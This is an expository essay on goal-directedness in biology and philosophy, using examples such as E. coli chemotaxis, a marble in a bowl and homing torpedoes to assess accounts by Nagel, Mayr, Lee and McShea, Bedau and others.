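# Goal-directedness without a mind, and what it means for defining AI agents

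## The question and the terms it needs

Goal-directedness is the tendency of a process or system towards some end. Philosophers and biologists have argued since antiquity about what else it requires, and especially about whether something without a mind can have a goal. This debate is part of the study of teleology, which means both explanation by ends or purposes and the property of having them. Four processes that each reach a regular end state show why the question is difficult.

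The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* reaches food by swimming in nearly straight runs, separated by tumbles that turn it in a new direction. According to *Drift velocity of bacterial chemotaxis in dynamic chemical environments*, the same motors produce both movements. When they turn counterclockwise, the cell's flagella (the filaments it swims with) form a bundle and push it forward; when one or more turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles. In a uniform liquid, the cell wanders at random, with runs lasting about a second on average and tumbles about a tenth of a second. Where there is more food on one side, the cell compares the concentration now with the concentration a moment ago and runs for longer when it is rising, so it drifts to the food despite many wrong turns. *Run-and-tumble particles learning chemotaxis* puts the range of this sense at about five orders of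 magnitude of concentration, starting from about three molecules of the chemical per cell volume.

A marble released anywhere on the rim of a bowl rolls back and forth until it comes to rest at the bottom.

The average body size of a group of animals can rise over millions of years. This trend has a direction, even though no species in the group is trying to grow and an average can't try to do anything.

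*How do hurricanes form?*, from the US ocean and weather agency NOAA, lists the ingredients for a hurricane: an existing weather disturbance, thunderstorms, winds that differ little in speed and direction, and sea water of at least 26.5 °C over a depth of 50 metres. Water evaporates from the warm sea, rises, and condenses into cloud, which releases heat. The heat makes the air rise further, more air flows in underneath, and the sea warms that air too. The result is always the same pattern, a mass of wind and cloud turning around a centre.

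Which of these has a goal? The tempting answer is the bacterium and nothing else, but it is surprisingly hard to say what the bacterium has that the marble lacks. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, contrast the bacterium with a thrown ball: when a gust of wind knocks the ball off course, it stays off course, while the bacterium recovers. The marble recovers too. It also gets to the bottom from many starting points, as the bacterium gets to the food. (The usual names for these two abilities are persistence and plasticity.)

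Many definitions of an AI agent depend on the term "goal-directed", which can be defined loosely enough to include marbles or strictly enough that it may exclude every machine.

### The puzzle of backward causation

To say that the bacterium swam the way it did because there was food to reach is to explain the swimming by something that happens after it, and causes do not come after their effects. The problem is worse when the goal is never reached. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) challenges several definitions of goal-directedness with the case of a salmon swimming toward the stream where it hatched, which has since dried up. The salmon will never arrive, so its arrival cannot be what causes it to swim.

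There is a familiar explanation of how a future goal can guide a person's actions. In one of McShea and Babcock's examples, a person intends to clear the pine cones from the front yard. This person pictures the yard without pine cones, puts on shoes, gets distracted, stops for a snack, and eventually goes out. The clear yard lies in the future, but the picture and the intention exist now and move the person to act, so the future doesn't have to cause the present. This explanation works only where there is a mind to hold the picture, and bacteria, marbles, averages and storms don't have one.

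One can try to explain a system's goal by appealing to its designer's mind. A thermostat has no idea of a warm room, but the engineer who designed it did. Poręba (2024), in *From Teleology to Backward Causation*, points out that such explanations move the whole mystery to the designer's intentions, which they assume and cannot explain. They also don't apply to the storm, which nobody designed.

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr counted both problems among four reasons why biologists distrust talk of purposes. *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists the four: teleology seems to invoke a special life-force, to require backward causation, to conflict with mechanistic explanation (because of the first two), and to attribute minds to things that have none. Physicists met the same trouble earlier and stopped appealing to purposes altogether.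 According to Mossio and Bich's *What makes biological organisation teleological?* (2014), physicists since the nineteenth century have used other principles, such as the second law of thermodynamics, to account for systems that settle into stable states even after a disturbance.

Aristotle thought that a living thing's end lies within it. An embryo, on his view, develops towards its own form through an internal principle of change. Kant, in 1790, thought that people cannot help understanding organisms as if they had purposes, because of the limits of human understanding. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh proposed the word "teleonomic" for end-directed systems, so that his colleagues could describe them without accepting what he took to be Aristotle's view, that the end itself produces the behaviour. He was wrong about Aristotle, who distinguished ends from the causes that produce behaviour.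 He was also not the first to use the word. Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, found that the psychologist Floyd Allport had used it in 1937 to describe a person's behaviour in terms of the purposes the person seems to be carrying out.

Pittendrigh's distinction between describing and explaining is worth keeping, even if one rejects the new word. A biologist has to notice that a process is end-directed before looking for the reason. And, as Hennig argues, if a description already contains an explanation, biologists have to drop the description when the explanation fails. But the distinction leaves open what makes "end-directed" true of the bacterium and false of the marble, if it is false of the marble.

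The answers that philosophers and biologists now take seriously all use something in the present or past to explain what the future end seemed to explain. They differ on what that something is and where it is found. Mayr proposed a program laid down in the genes. Field theory, which McShea and Babcock defend, proposes a larger physical structure around the guided object. Other candidates are feedback, an inner state that represents the goal, and the way an organism maintains itself.

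First impressions will not settle the question, because people tend from a young age to see intention where there is none. Okasha gives the example of *Portia* spiders, which hunt other animals and make long detours around obstacles, losing sight of their prey on the way. They seem to scan the ground first and plan a route, but experiments have shown that they use a rule of thumb, turning one way or the other depending on whether there are horizontal lines in their field of view at that moment. This is strong evidence against planning but much weaker evidence against goal-directedness, since the spider still gets around the obstacle to its prey. The things that theorists call goal-directed range from a tadpole's growth to a salmon's journey, and knowing how one of them works doesn't help us understand another. Okasha suggests that they may have nothing in common except the reaction they provoke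 in us. If he is right, the question of which of the four processes has a goal is partly a question about human psychology.

Some of the disagreement is only verbal. Researchers on animal behaviour often reserve "goal-directed" for behaviour that comes from a mental representation of the goal. To test for this, they teach a rat to press a lever for food, then put it off that food. If the rat keeps pressing, they call the pressing a habit. Their standard example of mere instinct is an insect that flies towards light, but Mayr and most others in the older debate would have called the insect goal-directed. Bacteria and storms are a problem only under this older, broader use, which does not rule them out at the start.

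### Goal and function

A goal is also easy to confuse with a function, which is what a part or trait is for. The heart's function, for example, is to pump blood. Noses hold up glasses, but only by accident, so that isn't their function. On the standard account, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it.

Within an organism, more things have functions than have goals. A stag's antlers have a function, but as Okasha observes, it makes no sense to ask what their goal is, because antlers do not do anything that could be directed at an outcome. Only behaviours and processes can have goals. When a behaviour has both a goal and a function, the two often look identical. Attracting mates, for example, is both the function and the goal of a bird's courtship dance.

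The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that a behaviour's goal can differ from its function. His example was freshwater plankton, small drifting animals that change their depth over the course of the day. He wrote that experiments with artificial light show the goal of this movement is to keep the brightness around the animal roughly constant. He thought its function is to keep the oxygen supply constant, since oxygen in the water normally varies with sunlight. So a behaviour can have one thing as its goal but exist because of another that goes along with it.

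Wright had the biology wrong. Okasha notes that light is the main cue, but the advantage of the movement is probably safety from predators rather than oxygen. *Two hundred years of zooplankton vertical migration research* (2021) supports this view, describing animals that feed near the surface at night, when predators that hunt by sight are least dangerous, and spend the day in deeper, darker water. The distinction still holds after this correction, and may even be clearer. In a lake, dim light and safety go together, but a bright lamp over a tank with no fish would presumably still send the plankton down, and they would reach their goal of dim light without gaining anything.

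Wright also thought that a function could be a later consequence of the goal, and here Okasha is less convinced. Take a behaviour *b* that brings about a goal *g*, which in turn brings about a benefit *c*:

*b* → *g* → *c*

If *c* helps the animal survive and reproduce, then so does *g*, by way of *c*. We can therefore call *g* the function with as much justification as *c*, and can always choose to treat function and goal as the same. They must differ only in cases like the plankton, where the benefit accompanies the goal but does not result from it. Okasha adds that picking out one link of a causal chain as "the" function is partly a matter of convention, and he suspects that the same is true of "the" goal. The plankton example supports this, because the lamp experiment shows that their movement follows light and not oxygen, but not whether the goal is steady light in the water or a steady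 signal from the animal's own eye. Finding that out would take another experiment, perhaps one that shades the eye.

Goals also differ from functions in how they apply to the whole animal. If the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach a warmer place, we can also say that this is the swallow's goal in flying south. But the function of a part is not always a function of the whole animal.

Of the four processes at the start, only the bacterium's swimming plainly has a function. A rule that nothing has a goal unless it has a function would need a separate argument, because goal and function can differ within a single animal. The rule would exclude the marble, the average and the storm.

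### Words for where a process goes

Physicists and mathematicians can describe where a process is heading without mentioning ends, and most modern accounts of goal-directedness borrow their terms.

The *state space* of a system is the set of all conditions it could be in. Position and speed are enough to describe a car on a straight road, so its state space is a plane with one axis for each, and every point on the plane is a position and speed the car could have. A *trajectory* is the path a system takes through its state space over time. When the car brakes for a red light, its trajectory is a curve that ends at zero speed.

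An *attractor* is a state, or a set of states, to which a system's dynamics lead from a surrounding range of states. A cup of coffee on a desk has one at room temperature. To a good approximation its temperature *T* changes at the rate

d*T*/d*t* = −*k*(*T* − *T*<sub>room</sub>),

where *k* is a positive number that depends on the cup. If the coffee starts at *T*<sub>0</sub>, its temperature after a time *t* is

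*T*(*t*) = *T*<sub>room</sub> + (*T*<sub>0</sub> − *T*<sub>room</sub>)e<sup>−*kt*</sup>.

The last term shrinks towards zero whatever *T*<sub>0</sub> was, so hot coffee cools, iced coffee warms up, and coffee that someone reheats halfway through starts again from a higher temperature. The rate of change depends on the current temperature, not on anything later. An attractor therefore doesn't require backward causation. We can predict the coffee's final temperature, but the prediction plays no part in producing it.

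A *constraint* is a structure that limits or channels a process while staying unchanged on the timescale of that process. The bowl constrains the marble in this sense. A garden hose directs the flow of water and doesn't change during a watering, but the sun will crack it over ten summers, so whether something counts as a constraint depends on the timescale.

A *gradient* is a change in some quantity from one place to another, such as the smell of bread getting stronger as you approach a bakery. The bacterium's food forms a gradient. An energy gradient is a difference, such as in temperature, that drives a flow.

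The last term is *far from equilibrium*. A system is at equilibrium when no differences remain to drive change in it, as the coffee is once it reaches room temperature. A candle flame is far from equilibrium. It keeps its shape for hours only because wax and oxygen keep flowing in and heat and gas keep flowing out.

In these terms the marble and the hurricane are nearly opposites. The marble loses energy to friction until it comes to rest at an equilibrium. A hurricane lasts only as long as something keeps it away from equilibrium. According to the National Park Service, it dies out over land or cold water, where heat or moisture runs out. Average body size is a trajectory along a single axis. The rise on the graph does not show whether there is an attractor at larger sizes, a push toward larger sizes throughout, or only a minimum size that the average can move away from.

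None of this yet distinguishes the bacterium from the coffee. If reaching an attractor were enough to have a goal, room temperature would be the goal of any cup of coffee left to stand. Mossio and Bich think that living things differ because they actively pursue their goal states, whereas outside factors merely direct a physical system to its own. That matches most people's intuition, but "actively" needs a meaning we can check against real systems. The search for one usually starts with behaviour that an observer can measure.

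## Persistence and plasticity, and how they are measured

In the 1940s and 1950s, several philosophers and biologists tried to describe goal-directed behaviour by what an observer can see. E. S. Russell, a Scottish marine biologist, gave an early list of observable features in a 1945 book. The Nature Institute reprinted an abridged version of the chapter in 2018 as *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*. Later writers kept two of his observations, that an animal keeps acting until it reaches its goal and that it can reach the same goal in different ways and from different starting points.

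The usual example in the later literature is a homing torpedo, which steers by the sound of the ship it is chasing. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, imagine the noise of passing whales drawing the torpedo off course. Once the whales have gone, it turns back towards the ship. This is *persistence*, the tendency to return to a path towards an end after being knocked off it. The crew could have launched the torpedo from the south or the west, and it would have found its way to the ship in both cases. This is *plasticity*, the ability to find a path towards an end from many starting points.

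The thrown ball that a gust knocks off course has neither persistence nor plasticity, because nothing that acts on it in flight depends on where its target is. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* describes persistence as a balance between deflecting forces and restoring forces. The gust deflects the ball, and no restoring force acts against it. The ball also lacks plasticity, since two balls thrown in exactly the same way from spots ten metres apart land ten metres apart.

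The terms have changed over the years, which can confuse readers of the older books. In 1950 Gerd Sommerhoff wrote of systems that modify their behaviour with respect to a target. In 1953 R. B. Braithwaite used "plasticity" for having more than one way to reach a goal, as when an animal finds its usual route to food blocked and tries another. According to Salmon's *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, Braithwaite used a separate word, "variancy", for reaching the goal under many different starting and background conditions. Ernest Nagel used "plasticity" for both alternative routes and different starting points, and "persistence" for the adjustments a system makes when something threatens to stop it reaching its goal. Most writers now follow Nagel's usage.

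Nagel also worked out a more formal version, which Tugby reconstructs in *Teleology* (2024). It describes a system of several parts that tends to be in a state *G*. A change in one part is a "primary variation" if it would take the system out of *G* if the other parts stayed the same. The system is directed towards *G* if the other parts respond in a way that keeps it in *G* or brings it back. Nagel's example was human blood, which is about 90% water. A long drink raises that share. The kidneys and muscles then change the rates at which they remove water from the blood and release water into it, until the share is close to 90% again.

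These definitions don't mention minds, or even living things. Suppes (1980), in his review of Nagel's *Teleology Revisited*, considered this the important point, because it allows one analysis to cover both kidneys and torpedoes. The definitions also make claims about goals testable. As Tugby explains, we can guess a system's goal, put the system in different situations, and see whether it changes its behaviour to still reach that goal. We don't have to know what any of its parts are for. This matters to people who, like Tugby, define a part's function by its contribution to the goal of the whole, because their definition would be circular if we needed to know the functions to identify the goal.

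Nagel had another argument for defining goal-directedness by behaviour. Since nobody can look at the internal program that supposedly controls an organism, he argued, our judgements about goals must rest on something else. Okasha replies that this confuses how we recognise a goal-directed process with what makes it goal-directed. I think most readers will agree that he is right. Persistence and plasticity could still be good evidence of goal-directedness, as a fever is good evidence of an infection, even if they don't define it.

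### Counting moves towards the goal

Lee and McShea postpone defining goal-directedness and set out to measure persistence and plasticity in systems that almost everyone already calls goal-directed.

The simplest measure of persistence would be the share of moves that bring a system closer to its goal. If it makes *N* moves and *G* of them are good, that share is *G*/*N*. But something that moves at random will also get closer now and then, and a random mover should score zero. So Lee and McShea subtract *R*, the share of good moves that chance alone would produce in that place, and rescale the result so that a perfect score is 1:

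*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

The numerator is how much the system beat chance by, and the denominator is the most it could have beaten chance by. If a beetle on a straight twig makes 100 moves, 65 of them towards a drop of sap, then *R* is 0.5, because the twig has only two directions, and *P* is (0.65 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.30.

On a grid, *R* depends on the location. Suppose a counter moves one step at a time along the grid lines, and its goal is two steps away in a straight line. In the open it has four possible moves and only one brings it closer, so *R* is 1/4. At the edge of the grid, one of the other three moves is missing, so *R* is 1/3. In a corner, every available move may lead towards the goal, in which case *R* is 1 and *P* is undefined because its formula would divide by zero.

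If 50 moves in 100 are good, the beetle on the twig is doing no better than chance, and its *P* is 0. For the counter beside the edge, *P* is (1/2 − 1/3)/(2/3) = 0.25, and in the open part of the grid it is 0.33. An observer who is mistaken about the layout will therefore miscalculate the persistence.

(Researchers who study random walks use "persistence" for something else, the tendency to keep moving in the same direction. A bacterium that swims straight away from its food is very persistent in their sense and not at all in this one.)

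Persistence means recovering from disturbances, but the formula doesn't include them. Lee and McShea reason that a system that recovers will tend to move towards its goal from wherever it is. This works for bacteria, since every tumble can throw them off course, but it works badly for a thrown ball. A ball thrown accurately on a calm day gets closer to its target throughout its flight, so its *P* is 1, even though it couldn't correct its course if wind blew it aside. A high score therefore means little unless the data include disturbances.

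### Comparing path length with starting distance

Nagel's test of plasticity was whether a system can reach its goal from various starting points. Lee and McShea could not use this test unchanged, because on a line or a flat grid even a random walker eventually reaches every point unless a boundary or force keeps it away. They instead looked at how much longer the path gets when the system starts farther from the goal.

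A system that always heads straight for its goal travels exactly its starting distance. If we plot path length against starting distance for many such trips, we get a line with a slope of 1. Less direct systems have steeper lines. Plasticity is

*Q* = 1/*S*,

where *S* is the slope. If each extra metre of starting distance adds four metres to the path, *S* is 4 and *Q* is 0.25.

The slope uses the median path length at each starting distance, because a few very long paths would distort the mean. A path can't be shorter than the starting distance, but it can be any amount longer. Unlike *P*, *Q* has no correction for edges and obstacles.

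### Bacteria in a channel

Lee and McShea first tried the measures on *E. coli*, using recordings from the Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology. The bacteria swam in a narrow channel between a reservoir with no attractant and one with a high concentration of it, so the concentration rose steadily along the channel. *E. coli* cannot metabolise the attractant, so the bacteria, like the plankton under a lamp, were responding to a cue without getting the benefit that usually comes with it.

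The researchers recorded each bacterium's position along the channel every half second, and counted a move as good if it ended at a higher concentration. They discarded tracks shorter than two seconds, which left about 265,000 moves. They divided the channel into ten equal bands and a narrow eleventh to keep conditions within each band roughly uniform. Nothing blocked movement in either direction, so *R* was 0.5.

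In nine of the eleven bands, *P* was between about 0.03 and 0.05. In one typical band, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (about 52%) were good. In the bands at the two ends, *P* was roughly 0 and 0.16, probably because tracks near the ends were more likely to break off and drop out of the data.

An advantage of two moves in 100 is surprisingly small for such a popular example of a goal-directed organism. The advantage is real, since *P* was positive in all nine middle bands on each of the three days of recording. But the size of the score depends heavily on what counts as one move. Suppose a walker on a line, far from its goal, makes 52 good steps in 100. Measured step by step, its *P* is 0.04. If we look only at where the same walker ends up after every 101 steps, it will have come closer about 66 times in 100, and its *P* will be about 0.31. The score rises because, over longer periods, the random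 steps largely cancel out and the small bias adds up.

To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea drew an arbitrary goal line across the channel and compared the paths of bacteria that started at different distances from it. The slope was 1.40, so *Q* was 0.71. With a second line, at a higher concentration, the slope was 1.99 and *Q* was 0.50.

These values are probably much too high. If a bacterium moved in equal steps and 52 in 100 went the right way, its average path to a line 100 units away would be 100/0.04 = 2,500 units. A slope of 1.4 implies about 140. Most of the difference presumably arises because the analysis included only bacteria that reached the line during the recording. This time limit excluded more of the bacteria that started farther away, because they more often take long paths, so the slope came out too low. Lee and McShea acknowledge that the selection favours short paths,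 but they see no reason to expect a systematic error in the slope.

### A finger on a warm plate

In the second demonstration, a person searched for a heat source hidden under a metal plate. The plate had a grid of 17 by 9 points, about 2.5 cm apart. The person put one finger on the centre and moved it along the grid lines, one point at a time, until it reached the source. There were 40 runs, with the source in a new place each time.

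Lee and McShea sorted the moves by their distance from the source and worked out an average *R* for each distance. Some of the results were:

| Distance from source (grid units) | Good moves / all moves | *R* | *P* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–2 | 89 / 136 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3–4 | 85 / 120 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 5–6 | 72 / 132 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 8–9 | 19 / 38 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 13–14 | 4 / 10 | 0.52 | −0.24 |
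| 16–17 | 2 / 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

On average, the person first felt the heat at a distance of 3.9 units, and persistence was clearly higher within that distance. The values at the largest distances are too unreliable to use, because the perfect score in the last row is based on only two moves.

At middle distances, the person usually couldn't feel any heat, yet *P* was still above zero. Lee and McShea's explanation is that the person could see the edges of the plate and tended to turn away from them towards unexplored areas. This way of searching often brought the finger closer to the source without any guidance from the heat. So a positive *P* doesn't show that the supposed goal, or anything coming from it, is steering the system.

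The plasticity slope was 5.67, which gives a *Q* of 0.18. This is worse than the bacteria's result, but in many runs the person started too far away to feel any warmth, and their wandering before they felt it counted towards the path length. Lee and McShea warn against comparing the two species because the tasks were so different.

### Degrees and dimensions

Lee and McShea conclude from this work that goal-directedness is a matter of degree and that it has at least two partly independent components.

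The first idea is older than they suggest. They describe the twentieth-century debate as treating goal-directedness as all or nothing, but Tugby points out that Braithwaite and Nagel both thought persistence and plasticity came in degrees. For Nagel, the degree depended on the range of changes a system could compensate for. This differs from *P*, the strength of a system's bias towards its goal in one setting. A heating system that held a room at exactly 20 °C in mild weather but failed completely in a hard frost would have a strong bias over a narrow range.

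The measurements show that the marks vary by degree. The same person looking for the same kind of heat source was much more persistent close to it than far away. Goal-directedness itself may still be all-or-nothing. The level of a hormone in the blood can take any value, yet doctors can use it to tell whether someone is pregnant, which is a yes-or-no matter. Lee and McShea accept that some threshold or combination of scores could mark a sharp boundary.

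Their case for two components starts with a thought experiment. One person, with high persistence and low plasticity, keeps a goal in mind all the time but pursues it inefficiently, in tiny zigzags that nearly always lead slightly closer to it. Another person, with low persistence and high plasticity, mostly makes small aimless movements but now and then concentrates and covers a great distance in a straight line.

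The example works because *P* depends only on the number of good moves, while *Q* depends on their length. If all steps are the same length, a walker on a line with a steady bias *P* needs on average *d*/*P* steps to cover a distance *d*, so the slope is 1/*P* and *Q* equals *P*. Lee and McShea suggest that a better version of their measure might give more weight to moves that make more progress. On a line, weighting moves by length would turn *P* into the distance gained divided by the distance travelled, which is nearly the same as *Q*.

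They also cite the demonstrations, in which the bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity and the person had the reverse. This is weak evidence, because one experiment used selected tracks and the other used blind starts. Goal-directedness may well have several dimensions, but Nagel's range of disturbances is a better candidate for a second dimension than *Q* is. Lee and McShea mention another possibility, the steadiness of a system's persistence over time.

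The measures are still useful, especially for comparing cases that differ in only one way, such as the same bacteria in a shallow and a steep gradient, or an older and a newer model of floor-sweeping robot in the same room.

### Choosing the goal first

An observer has to choose a goal before counting any moves, and the formulas barely restrict the choice. The arbitrary line across the channel produced a plasticity score of 0.71, even though nothing about it made it a goal for the bacteria.

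We can compare candidate goals by their scores. If we took the end of the channel with no attractant as the goal, *P* would be about −0.04 in most bands, and we could reject that candidate. But we could not use *P* to choose between two points that both lie farther up the channel, since every move towards one is also a move towards the other. The same problem arises whenever two things occur together, as light and oxygen do in Wright's plankton example. To tell which one is the goal, we have to change one without changing the other.

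A missing goal affects the two measures differently. The salmon whose home stream has dried up can still have a high *P*, because we can count its moves towards where the stream used to be, but it has no *Q*, because it never completes a path.

The measures also assume that the goal attracts the system and stays roughly where it is, so they don't cover a rabbit running away from a fox, and they fit the homing torpedo badly if the ship is moving. Lee and McShea think the measures could be extended to changes other than movement through space, such as temperature changes in a house with a thermostat, where a good move is one towards the set temperature. It is hard to say what the space would be for human desires and private thoughts, or how to observe a move in it.

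Lee and McShea set no score above which a system counts as goal-directed, and the bacteria show how hard it would be to choose one. A threshold of 0.03 would include most of the *E. coli* results, but also a cork bobbing at random in a pond with a very faint current. A threshold high enough to exclude the cork would also exclude the bacteria. Requiring plasticity as well may not help, because Bedau argues that a marble in a bowl is both persistent and plastic, so anyone who denies that it has a goal must find some other difference between the marble and the kidneys.

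## Why a ball in a bowl troubles every definition

A marble released at the rim of a bowl is plastic, because it reaches the bottom from any starting point, and persistent, because it still gets there if someone flicks it on the way. Bedau notes that its rolling back and forth doesn't rule it out as goal-directed, because theorists who define goals by behaviour allow such systems to oscillate around their goals.

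The marble can even get perfect scores on Lee and McShea's measures, far above those of the bacteria. In a bowl of thick syrup, it would creep down the side without overshooting. Every move would bring it closer to the bottom, so *P* would be 1. Its path would be exactly as long as its starting distance from the bottom, measured along the surface, so *Q* would be 1 too.

Nagel admitted that almost any process that returns to an equilibrium is persistent and plastic. He thought a label that fits nearly everything would be useless, so he and others looked for a further condition that kidneys and torpedoes meet but marbles don't.

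### Signals from the goal

One candidate was negative feedback. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour that depends on the margin of error, the difference between the system's present state and its goal. Its best example was the homing torpedo, whose error is the angle between its course and the direction of the target ship.

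It is less obvious than it seems that this excludes the marble. Where the side of the bowl slopes at an angle *θ*, gravity pulls a marble of mass *m* back along the surface with a force

*F* = *mg* sin *θ*,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The sides of an ordinary bowl get steeper towards the rim, so a larger error produces a larger correction. Tugby replies that a feedback system also has something like a sensor, which detects the error, and a loop through which its output affects its later input. The marble has no sensor. But then the sensor is what separates it from the torpedo, since both correct in proportion to their error.

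Rosenblueth and colleagues had another way to exclude the marble. They called behaviour purposeful only if it was active, meaning that the object itself supplies the energy. The marble's energy comes from whoever lifted it to the rim. But they also classed a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the energy stays in the air outside the bird, so their rule would deny a goal to a vulture while it soars towards a carcass. They may have been willing to count some simple objects as goal-directed anyway. Tugby points out that in 1950 Rosenblueth and Wiener were willing to call a magnetic compass goal-directed, and a compass needle settles towards north much as a marble settles in a bowl.

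The best-known objection to the feedback account came from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, who pointed out in 1959 that people look for things that do not exist. Lee and McShea give the examples of the philosopher's stone and the Holy Grail. An alchemist who tries one recipe after another is clearly pursuing a goal, but a stone that does not exist cannot send him any signals.

When the goal never appears, it can also be hard to say what it was. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) discusses Scheffler's example of a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat would chase a mouse if one came out, but that can't be what makes a mouse its goal. It would also go for a bowl of cream if someone put one down, and it isn't waiting for cream. And if its owner offered it salmon just as the mouse appeared, it would ignore the mouse, even though it had been waiting for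 one. Adding "provided nothing gets in the way" doesn't solve the problem, because we can't list everything that might get in the way, and if the phrase means "in the way of the goal", the definition is circular.

In 1979, Frederick Adams tried to save the feedback account by saying that the signals come from an internal representation of the goal. For the alchemist, this is his idea of the stone, and for a thermostat, it is the position of the dial. This explains how the alchemist can seek a stone that doesn't exist, but it also means that a system must represent a goal to have one, and critics doubt that a dial represents anything to a thermostat.

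### Independent variables

Nagel added a condition, taken from Sommerhoff, that the variables controlling the system must be independent, or "orthogonal". At any given moment, and within certain limits, each variable could have any value regardless of the values of the others. The marble seems to fail this test because the slope under it determines the force pulling it back, as the formula above shows.

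Nagel's example of a system that passes the test was James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine spins a pair of weighted arms. When the engine runs too fast, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. If we disconnect the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, because no law of nature connects the two.

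The same goes for the water in the blood. No law of physics sets how fast a kidney must remove water when the blood is 92% water. A healthy kidney removes water faster at that level because of how the body is built, but a diseased one may not.

This condition is hard to state so that it excludes only the right things. Bedau tries several versions. One requires two independent variables of any kind. A pendulum hanging from a rubber band meets this requirement, because the length of the band changes with the temperature and gravity does not. Another requires two independent *restoring* forces. A pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath meets that requirement, though nobody thinks the magnet gives the pendulum a goal.

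We could also require the restoring forces to work together. This would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but also the regulation of water in the blood, since the kidneys and muscles each respond to the water level and not to each other. Requiring corrections to be independent of disturbances would be even worse, because a good regulator matches its corrections to the disturbances.

Nagel eventually allowed this match, provided that it comes from how the system is put together and not from the laws of nature alone. The governor meets this condition, but so does the marble, since gravity brings a pushed marble back only if the bowl is there. McShea objects more generally that a governor obeys natural laws just as a marble does, and so does the factory that made the governor. There seems to be no principled way to say which of them is "merely" obeying laws.

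Making a system more complicated than the marble does not necessarily give it a goal. Bedau describes a pendulum that has no goal, even though its magnet gets its power from a distant waterfall and its rubber band warms and cools with the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

Nagel's account is also hard to apply to people who pursue impossible goals. It requires that a system be able to adjust itself into some combination of states that achieves the goal, and Douglas Ehring objected in 1984 that an impossible goal has no such combination. Thomas Hobbes, for example, spent more than twenty years trying to square the circle (construct a square with the same area as a given circle). In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that this can't be done with a ruler and compass. Hobbes had a goal and kept changing his method when critics found mistakes, but no change could have achieved it.

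Bedau concludes that counting variables will never identify goal-directed systems, and that the marble isn't goal-directed because its return to the bottom of the bowl has no value for anyone. He imagines an animal whose organ of balance is a marble in a bowl. The physics is the same, but the marble's movement now helps the animal stay upright, so it is part of a goal-directed system.

This explains our intuitions better than any of the conditions on variables, but it has counterexamples too. Rosenblueth and Wiener mentioned a weapon that hunts victims its designer never meant it to harm. Such a weapon could be as persistent and plastic as any torpedo while benefiting nobody. Bedau would accept a system that someone merely intended to be valuable, but the designer intended the weapon to hit other targets, so that intention does not explain why these victims are its goal.

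### A program inside

Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, thought philosophers were wrong to put stones and organisms in the same category. He called a process "teleomatic" if it reaches its end automatically, through natural laws. Hot iron cools to the temperature of its surroundings, a falling stone stops when it hits the ground, and the marble settles at the bottom of the bowl. He called a process "teleonomic" if it owes its direction to a program, as a bird's migration does.

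Mayr defined a program as coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it towards a goal. Some programs are complete in an animal's DNA, while others also depend on experience. A gosling's program, for example, makes it follow a parent, but the gosling has to learn which animal that is. The nervous system also contains programs, such as the one that controls a male turkey's display.

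This account can explain behaviour whose goal is missing. The salmon's program existed before the salmon set out, and it doesn't depend on whether the stream still has water. Feedback matters less on this view. Mayr thought that feedback makes behaviour more precise, but that the mechanism that starts the behaviour makes it goal-directed.

Mayr's definition of a program contains the word "goal". Without that word, it covers any prearranged information that controls a process, and it is not clear why the shape of a bowl shouldn't count. The shape is physical, it exists before the marble starts to roll, and it determines where the marble ends up. Mayr would say that the shape isn't coded, and that the marble would behave the same way in any similar bowl, whereas programs are highly specific. But he had trouble drawing this line. In 1974 he suggested that loaded dice could count as teleonomic,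 although a loaded die lands heavy side down for much the same reason that a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. By 1992 he treated all human artefacts as mere analogies, which excludes both the dice and the torpedo.

Okasha describes two counterexamples that Nagel raised. The first is the knee reflex, which the body's programming produces but which doesn't seem to have a goal, so the account includes too much. The second is the clock. Mayr wanted to include its workings, but they are as automatic as the fall of a stone, so a consistent ban on automatic processes would exclude them.

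The clock is a weak counterexample, because people disagree about whether it has a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues said it doesn't, since its movement leads to no final state. Once Mayr had dropped artefacts from his account, he no longer needed to include the clock.

His answer about the knee is less convincing. He called some reflexes teleonomic, such as the blink that protects the eye, but he thought the knee jerk was an irrelevant by-product of certain nerves, like the sound of a beating heart. This changes the test from whether a reflex has a program to whether it is useful. He also seems to have been wrong about the knee. The reflex that a doctor's hammer sets off resists stretching of the thigh muscle and helps stop a standing person's knees from buckling. That makes it a small feedback system, and a better candidate for having a goal than either Mayr or Nagel supposed.

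Okasha's more basic objection is that DNA does not work like a program. Which genes are active often depends on conditions outside the cell, so it is hard to maintain that instructions in the genome start the process and control it from then on.

### Wanting, or something like it

Woodfield (1976) started from people instead. He argued that the core idea of having a goal is wanting something, and that we extend this idea to any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like wanting.

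Defining goals by wants solves several of the earlier problems. The alchemist wants the philosopher's stone and Hobbes wanted to square the circle, whether or not either could succeed. The cat wants a mouse, even though it would also enjoy cream. A marble has nothing resembling a want, so it has no goal.

It also makes sense of people who are bad at pursuing their goals. Okasha points out that people often take up a goal briefly and drop it, or give up when their first attempt fails. Their behaviour may be neither persistent nor plastic, but we still call it goal-directed, and the obvious reason is that they had the goal in mind.

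Nagel's counterexample was a tadpole turning into a frog. He considered this process clearly goal-directed, but the only inner state that could stand for the goal is something in the tadpole's genetic material, and he saw no useful sense in which that resembles a desire. Okasha agrees that growing legs is not much like deliberately pursuing something.

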